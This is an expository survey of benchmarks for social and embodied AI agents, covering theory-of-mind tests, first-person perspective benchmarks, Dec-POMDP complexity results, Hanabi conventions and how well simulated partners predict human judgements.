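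Suppose Jack says he will collect three logs but finds only two. Each log makes four planks, so he gets eight, then uses four to build a crafting table and has four left. A model that assumes he collected three logs will get eight planks instead of four. A model that ignores the planks used for the table will also get eight, and one that makes both mistakes will get twelve.

The model answers the other 175 questions after watching a third-person video of the completed game, subtitled with the conversation and the feedback on everyone's actions. The questions cover what the group was trying to make, who first made a certain item, and what a particular character did.

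| Questions | People | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, own belongings | 91.9% | 54.6% | 70.3% |
| First person, others' belongings | 89.0% | 47.6% | 55.1% |
| First person, all | 90.0% | 49.9% | 59.5% |
| Third person, all | 93.3% | 66.9% | 82.9% |

The models reasoned step by step to get their first-person scores. Without this reasoning, they averaged 40.6%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. GPT-4o was the best overall. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

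Fan and colleagues read the models' reasoning to find the causes of their errors. In first person, models lost track of materials that a character had used up, and treated a character's stated plan as already carried out despite a warning in the prompt. With the film, some mistook a preparatory step for the goal, concluding that a group building a boat wanted to collect logs. Others inferred too much, deciding that a group making doors must be building a house. Models also mixed up the characters Jack and John.

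### Why the two gaps don't measure viewpoint

On average, models scored 40.1 points below people in first person and 26.4 points below in third person. The difference of about 14 points is not a reliable measure of the effect of the first-person view, because the first-person average covers six models and only their runs with step-by-step reasoning, while the third-person average covers seven models and includes runs without it.

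Five models were tested on both benchmarks. The fair comparison counts only their step-by-step runs, where the gaps are about 37 points in first person and 16 in third. That is a larger difference than when other runs are included.

Even that difference can't be attributed to viewpoint, because the questions and the available information also differ. Listing exactly what Jack holds at a given moment takes memory and arithmetic, whereas the film usually shows the group finishing the object it set out to make. A first-person model also has to infer whether John's attempt to collect wood worked, while the film's subtitles give the result. To measure the effect of viewpoint, researchers would have to ask the same question about the same moment, with the same facts available from both positions.

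Models trailed people by 37 points on questions about their own character's belongings, nearly as much as the 41 points on questions about others. A model playing Jack has the game's feedback on everything Jack did, and nobody is hiding anything from it, so much of the first-person difficulty has nothing to do with understanding other minds.

None of the questions are about whether someone is sabotaging the work, either. The published scores combine the cooperative and obstructed games, so they don't show whether Jane's interference made the others harder to understand.

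### The view from behind home plate

A test of first-person perspective needs questions that a model can't answer just by keeping track of information. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to choose the action that suits its own position when other people in the scene are doing other things.

The first trial used EgoNormia, an existing set of questions about what the camera wearer should do next. In 543 questions, the option "none of the above" was replaced with something another person in the same video was doing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 32.4%, and it picked the new option about half the time. It picked the new option only 9.8% of the time when the action came from an unrelated video, which suggests that it chose the action because someone in the video was doing it.

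Copying is sometimes right, though. If everyone at a concert is clapping, the agent can clap too. Jung and colleagues therefore used only actions that one person at a time can perform, such as batting in a baseball game. They also chose ordinary photographs in which the photographer's hands and feet aren't visible, so a model can't find the answer by looking for its own body. Software and then human reviewers narrowed 118,287 photographs to 440, which yielded 1,000 questions. A language model proposed the right answers, and the researchers kept only those that two annotators independently accepted.

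One photograph shows a baseball game from behind home plate, with a batter waiting for the pitch. The prompt tells the model to imagine standing there and to choose the most appropriate next action, which has to be possible at once without moving elsewhere. The options are, in short:

- A: as an outfielder, watch the batter from deep in the grass
- B: as the catcher, crouch behind the plate with a glove
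- C: as the batter, hold the bat ready
- D: as the umpire, lean forward behind the plate to judge the pitch

Other people in the scene already have two of these jobs, which rules out B and C. The outfielder's job may be free, but the outfield is far from home plate, so A would mean moving, which leaves D. Qwen3.5, an open model, chose C, the batter's job.

Only 382 of the questions include an option like A that is in the wrong place. The other 618 have three options, two of which are other people's actions, so a model could answer them by finding the action that nobody in the picture is performing, without using its own position in the scene. The four-option questions are therefore the stricter test of perspective.

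### Copying the batter

In 650 of the questions the right answer is to do something, and in 350 it is passive, such as watching or listening.

| | All questions | Active answer | Passive answer | Copied someone else (four-option questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 200 questions | 94.5% | 93.2% | 97.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 66.1% | 50.9% | 94.3% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 58.3% | 40.9% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
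| Gemma 4 | 51.7% | 34.0% | 84.6% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.2% | 27.8% | 60.3% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 29.0% | 20.0% | 45.7% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 12.9% | 52.3% | 73.0% |
| Random choice | 30.2% | 30.1% | 30.2% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3.5 did worse than chance because they tended to pick what other people were doing. GPT-5.4 nearly matched the human score when the right answer was passive, but a general preference for standing back and watching would produce the same result. Its 50.9% score when the right answer was active is better evidence of how well it understood its own position.

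Jung and colleagues say that other people's actions influence models less as the models become more capable. The two GPT-5.4 rows fit that claim, since the model scored higher with more reasoning. But the small open version of Gemma 4 they tested beat Gemini 3 Flash by 12 points, so general ability is only part of the explanation. The human score comes from a single annotator, but the gap between human and model scores is too large for that to matter much.

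They also checked whether the models had misunderstood the task. Rewording the question in the first person changed little. Adding an explicit instruction not to choose what another person was doing raised Gemma 4 to 70.6% and Qwen3.5 to 57.1%. With that instruction, the three-option questions can be answered using only the elimination described above, yet Qwen3.5 still missed more than a third of them. It either couldn't tell who was doing what or didn't follow the instruction.

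*MindPower* (2025), a framework for robots that reason about people's beliefs, takes a related approach. According to Jung and colleagues, its prompt describes the model as a helpful robot, and only this wording distinguishes the model from the people in the scene.

Briefly training five open models on ordinary first-person footage lowered their average accuracy from 29.9% to 18.2%, while their scores on EgoThink, a test of understanding first-person scenes, hardly changed. Jung and colleagues suggest that such footage teaches models to look for hands and the objects in them. If so, a model that finds no hands of its own may focus on the nearest person's.

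Training on questions like EgoGapBench's own, but with different photographs, worked much better, raising Qwen3.5 from 29.0% to 75.2%. On the four-option questions, the share of answers that copied other people fell from 69.4% to 14.9%, but the share that chose the action in the wrong place rose from 6.3% to 23.0%. The model may have learned mainly to avoid whatever the people in the picture were doing, which is enough to solve the three-option questions without using position.

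### Choosing a gesture to go with the words

A robot in a conversation has to respond with its body as well as its voice. *SocialCoAct* includes a benchmark of 423 multiple-choice questions about real conversations filmed by one of the participants. Some questions are about the overall activity or the current speaker's intention. In the largest group, 239 questions, the model receives the robot's spoken reply and picks the sequence of gestures that fits it, with each gesture tied to particular words. The robot system built alongside the benchmark produces both the words and the gestures.

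Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max tied for the best overall score, 77.5%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.6 Luna did best on the gesture questions, with 72.8%. The best score on the hard questions was 46.5%, but a question counted as hard if at most one of four other models had answered it correctly, which makes low scores likely. There is no human score for comparison.

Three small models also answered the gesture questions from the transcript alone. Adding the images raised one model's score by 8.8 points and another's by 1.3, and lowered the third's by 4.2. Models of this size evidently rely heavily on the words, so a good score doesn't show that a model has understood the scene from the robot's position. The larger models weren't tested this way.

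## The benchmarks side by side, and why peers add difficulty

In EgoGapBench, a model sees one photograph and picks a sentence, while in PARTNR it tidies a house with a partner. Both involve other people in a physical scene, but they have little else in common. The table compares the main benchmarks on what the agent perceives, what it can do, what language is used for, who else is present and what counts towards the score.

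| Benchmark | Perceives | Can do | Language is for | Who else is present | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | The cells in front of it, as codes | Turn, step, handle objects | Receiving the command | Nobody | Carrying out the command |
| Embodied question answering | Camera images | Move, turn, answer | The question and the answer | Nobody | The answer; sometimes the route |
| LIGHT | Prose about the room and everyone in it | Talk, act, make gestures from a list | Perceiving, acting, conversing | A character played by a person or a model | Matching a human player; later, reaching quest goals |
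| Emergent communication (Mordatch and Abbeel) | Positions relative to itself | Move, look, utter a symbol | Telling partners a private goal | Partners that learn alongside it | Reward shared by all |
| SocialAI | The cells in front of it, and nearby speech | Turn, step, say set phrases | Getting information or help | Scripted peers | Completing the scene |
| SocialGrid | Nearby cells, as text | Step, do chores, vote; impostors kill | Reading the scene, casting votes | Other models, two of them impostors | Chores, votes, wins |
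| PARTNR | A text description of the house | Explore, fetch, place | Receiving a shared instruction | One partner, a model or a person | Conditions met, steps taken |
| EnactToM | Private facts, and the rooms it may enter | Search, open, place, send a few messages | Passing on what others lack | Partners who know other things | The team's physical goals; belief questions |
| S3IT | Images from chosen viewpoints, guests' answers | Interview, look, draw up a plan | Finding out wishes | Guests played by a model | Wishes satisfied |
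| ALIVE-World | A rendered view, with speech and positions as text | Approach, look, point, talk, interrupt | Persuading | Customers or committee members with moods | Reading people, changing minds |
| SoMi-ToM | Screenshots or a film, and the conversation | Choose an answer | Following the talk, reading the question | Three recorded characters | Correct answers |
| EgoGapBench | One photograph | Choose an answer | Reading the options | People in the photograph | The action that fits its own position |

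Agents in BabyAI and embodied question answering are alone. In SoMi-ToM and EgoGapBench other people are in view, but the model cannot affect them. The remaining benchmarks let an agent act among others, but they tend to offer either open conversation or detailed control of movement. LIGHT, S3IT and ALIVE-World let the agent talk freely but don't require it to control its own walking. SocialAI and SocialGrid make the agent navigate step by step, but SocialAI limits its speech to set phrases and SocialGrid has no discussion.

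No benchmark in the table combines camera images, step-by-step movement, open conversation and peers with something to hide. ALIVE-World comes closest, but its agent walks by naming the person it wants to approach rather than moving step by step. Only PARTNR has scored agents while they worked with a human partner. The most useful missing test would pair written and embodied versions of a social task, as ALFWorld did for household chores, and use the same peers in both.

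### One agent with a partial view

Researchers have a standard mathematical model for an agent that sees only part of its world, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, build it from these parts. (The paper dates from 2000, and a longer journal version with Robert Givan followed in 2002.)

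- a set of states, one of which is the start
- a set of actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s
- a set of observations, with O(o | a, s′), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′

The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. If it always saw the full state, the problem would be a Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent could choose each action using only the current state and the time. Because it sees only part of the state, its policy has to map the whole history of observations to an action, since an earlier observation, such as a key seen ten rooms ago, may matter now. A language model whose prompt keeps only the last 16 observations can therefore follow only some of the policies that a POMDP allows.

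BabyAI fits this model, and so does a lone agent exploring a house.

### Several agents, one reward, separate views

A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has two or more agents. The next state and the team's shared reward, R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) for m agents, depend on all the agents' actions together. Each agent gets its own observations and has to choose its actions using only its own history. With one agent, the model reduces to a POMDP.

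Mordatch and Abbeel's agents fit this description, as do the cooperative tasks in EnactToM. SocialGrid doesn't, because crewmates and impostors have opposing goals. Such games need a broader model, the partially observable stochastic game, in which each player has its own reward.

A small example shows why separate views matter. Agent A is in a kitchen and agent B is in a bedroom, with the door between them shut. At each of three steps, each room's lamp is on or off with equal probability, and each agent sees only the lamp in its own room. Then the door opens and each agent picks a room to finish in. The team scores if both pick the room whose lamp was on more often, or the kitchen if the lamps were on equally often.

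B's record of its lamp could be any of eight sequences, such as "on, off, on", and A cannot tell which from its own lamp. A has to pick a room that works well across all eight, knowing that B's choice will depend on B's record, while B faces the same problem about A. Their best strategy is to ignore the lamps and always meet in the kitchen, which succeeds for 42 of the 64 equally likely pairs of records.

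Now suppose B sends A one message before they choose, saying how many times its lamp was on. If the number is 0 or 3, A knows B's exact record. If it is 1 or 2, three records remain possible. A can now work out which room B will choose and go there too, but B still has to choose knowing nothing about A's lamp. If A replies with its own number, both know the answer.

| Messages | B's records that A must allow for | A's records that B must allow for | Best possible success rate |
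|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 66% |
| B reports its number | 1 or 3 | 8 | 75% |
| Both report | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 100% |

The three records that sometimes remain do no harm, because they all lead to the same choice. A good message needs to contain only what the decision depends on. EnactToM's agents were bad at picking that out when they used a scarce message on a minor matter.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) notes that the number of possible histories is the number of observations raised to the power of the number of steps. In the lamp game, a plan for one agent assigns a room to each of its 8 possible records, so there are 2⁸ = 256 plans per agent and 65,536 pairs of plans to compare. One more step doubles the number of records and squares the number of plans. After ten steps, each agent has 1,024 possible records, and its number of plans has 309 digits.

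### What the complexity result covers

Bernstein and colleagues study how hard it is to decide, from the complete rules of a task with fewer steps than states, whether any plan earns at least a certain reward. For an MDP, a computer can decide this in polynomial time, the usual standard for a fast method. For a POMDP, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers expect such problems to have no fast general method, but nobody has proved it.

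For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. It provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, because some problems in NEXP need more than polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues add that the worst cases "most likely" need doubly exponential time, but this is unproven.

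Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle asks whether a square grid can be filled with given types of tile while obeying rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the game, coin flips pick two positions on the grid, and each agent learns only one of them and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the positions are neighbours and the tiles clash. Because neither agent knows the other's position, the team can be sure of never losing only if both agents have agreed in advance on one legal arrangement of the entire grid. That plan can be enormous even though the game is short, since 40 coin flips are enough to pick two positions on a grid with more than a million.

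So no program can quickly solve every cooperative task where agents have separate views, and there is no general shortcut that turns such tasks into single-agent ones. The result doesn't show that any particular household task is hard. Like the results on seating plans, it describes how the time needed for the worst cases grows with the size of the task, and each task in PARTNR or EnactToM is fairly small. In the hard cases, each agent's right move also depends, in a great many possible situations, on something only the other has seen. In PARTNR, a wrong guess about the partner usually wastes a few steps.

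Some kinds of cooperation are provably easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* studies tasks in which the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. If each agent also affects and observes only its own part of the world, the problem is NP-complete, which is hard but well below NEXP. If, in addition, the team has a single goal state and every action costs the same, the problem takes only polynomial time to solve. Giving the team a goal, as household benchmarks do, doesn't make the problem easier by itself, but free and unlimited communication does. Agents that can share every observation as soon as they make it are in effect one agent with several bodies, and their task is again a POMDP.

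The theorem is also about planning with known rules. SocialAI's networks had to discover the rules by trial and error, which is a separate difficulty.

### A scripted guide is part of the room

Kovač and colleagues chose to train one learner among scripted characters to keep the computing time reasonable. That choice has a formal consequence. Let the state s include everything a peer's script keeps track of, as well as the last thing the peer said. Let σ(b | s) be the fixed probability that the script makes the peer do b. The agent's world then changes according to

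P*(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b).

Summing over the peer's possible actions removes the peer's action from the left-hand side. The remaining probabilities depend only on the state and the agent's own action, as a POMDP requires, so SocialAI is formally the same kind of problem as BabyAI.

TalkItOut has only eight hidden states, all equally likely, because any of four doors may be right and either guide may be the honest one. Suppose Jack says "red", and a liar picks evenly among the three wrong doors. If Jack is honest, red is right. If he is lying, red is wrong, and he had a one-in-three chance of naming it. The two explanations are equally likely, so the red door has a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. If the wizard then names John as the honest guide, the probability of red falls to 0 and each of the others rises to 1/3, and John's answer identifies the right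 door. The same arithmetic applies to reading a thermometer that may be faulty.

The same step works for any peer whose behaviour is fixed, including a language model with frozen weights. It also works for a peer that adapts during an episode, as long as its way of adapting stays the same and it resets between episodes. LIGHT's trained partner and ALIVE-World's customers are therefore also part of the environment for the tested model.

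Other agents can't be treated as a fixed part of the environment when they are learning too. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) trains an agent to fire the main engine of a simulated spacecraft while a partner controls the side thrusters. The paper freezes most of the partners, partly to avoid private codes, as LIGHT-Quests did, and partly because two agents that learn at once keep changing each other's environment. Among the benchmarks in the table, only Mordatch and Abbeel's agents learn at the same time. In EnactToM and SocialGrid the agents don't learn during play, but several copies of the tested model act at once. Replacing the model changes the whole team, so none of its members is a fixed part of the environment.

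SocialAI's difficulty therefore has to come from hidden state, rare rewards and finding out what works, rather than from other learners. The best plan for TalkItOut takes only a short conversation, but an untrained network gets no reward until it has found every step or made a lucky guess. When the liar was removed, a bonus for exploring was enough for an agent to learn the task.

Cooperative games can be difficult for the same reason. Researchers have often used *Overcooked*, in which two players prepare meals in a cramped kitchen, to test how well agents work with unfamiliar partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) traced most of the failures to poor coverage, meaning that the agents had not seen enough of the game's possible situations in training. They concluded that the game was unsuitable as a test of coordination and built a new version in which seeing every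 situation is not enough to succeed.

Kovač and colleagues would answer that peers still differ from objects, and this may be right as a claim about learning. Someone who already understands lying needs no practice to handle TalkItOut, while someone who treats the guides as two unreliable signs has to work out the pattern from scratch. The equation shows what kind of problem SocialAI is, but not the quickest way to learn to solve it. The equation also doesn't extend to real people, who learn from the agent and remember it the next day.

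### Hard without a body, and hard because of one

The card game Hanabi is socially demanding even though it involves no space or gaze and hardly any language. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's cards but not their own, and together they have to build coloured stacks in order. They can tell a partner about the partner's hand only through a limited supply of hints, such as pointing out all the red cards. Each player has information the other needs and they share one score, so Hanabi is a natural example of a Dec-POMDP.

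Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people get out of a hint beyond its literal content. If hints and visible cards leave eight possibilities for a card, and three of them would fit the stacks, then on a literal reading playing it should fail five times in eight. If such plays fail less often, the partner's choice of hint must have carried extra information. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicted, while pairs of simple rule-based programs did no better than predicted. When people played with an AI partner, the gap was 16.4 points, and it was larger with partners that chose hints by reasoning about intentions. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. Even so, the result counts against any claim that social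 difficulty requires a body.

Having a body can also make a test harder in ways that have little to do with peers. SocialGrid includes a planning oracle because agents that get lost give poor evidence about what others did. Chang and colleagues saw a similar problem in PARTNR when robots had to rely on learned movements and their own cameras. Juneja and colleagues run EnactToM tasks with the secrets made public, so that they can remove tasks that agents fail for such reasons.

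Response time can distort scores too. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model watches a simulated person cook, tidy a flat or change phone settings, and gives advice while the person makes planned mistakes. Zheng and colleagues ran the cooking tasks twice, once with a short fixed delay before each reply and once with each model's real response time. With real response times, Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 60.9% of tasks completed in time to 33.1%, while Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, hardly changed and took first place with 42.7%. The second test is more realistic, because late warnings are useless to a real cook, but it ranked first a model whose advice scored about 21% for quality, against Gemini's 58%.

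### Do simulated scores predict work with people?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Simulated users rank conversational models in roughly the order people would, but a model's scores with other AIs poorly predict whether people like it as a partner.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played Hanabi with two AI partners and rated them. The study compared the ratings with cross-play scores, which measure how well an agent plays with AIs it didn't train with. Excluding a bot that played at random, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The two agents with the highest cross-play scores got low ratings. Even the score a person and an AI achieved together had a correlation of only 0.20 with the rating. The correlations are based on hundreds of individual ratings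 of just seven agents, so differences in taste limit how high they could go. The ratings also measure whether people liked a partner, which isn't the same as whether the pair played well.

In PARTNR, Chang and colleagues' small trained model was only about 2% faster than the much larger one with a simulated partner, but 19% faster with real people. Quick replies matter more when the partner is a person who keeps moving.

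Other studies are more favourable to simulation. Zheng and colleagues asked 45 people to cook with three anonymous assistants and rank them. When two assistants were compared, the benchmark's quality score matched a participant's preference 78.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. Three assistants is a small sample, though, and the simulated users spoke to the assistants far more often than people did. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle other people's emotions in conversation, two simulators' rankings correlated with human judges' ranking at 0.82 and 0.70. The simulators' rankings correlated more closely with each other, at 0.93, so agreement between simulators can overstate how well either one matches people. Each simulator also favoured its own model, a bias that ALIVE-World's results couldn't rule out.

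*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) replaced some of the simulated colleagues in an office task with people. The people asked more clarifying questions, but the conversations and outcomes were similar. The comparison included only one agent, so it couldn't show whether a ranking of agents would hold with human colleagues.

Even when people take part in a benchmark, its score may not match what they think of the result. Zhou and colleagues asked people who had played τ-bench's customers whether their problem had been solved. The players said it had been solved in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures, and that it had not been solved, or only partly, in a third of those marked as successes. τ-bench checks the final state of a database, much as PARTNR and EnactToM check where the objects ended up.

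Simmons and colleagues designed a study to directly compare rankings from simulated partners with rankings from people in their spacecraft game, but they had not yet run it when they published the design.
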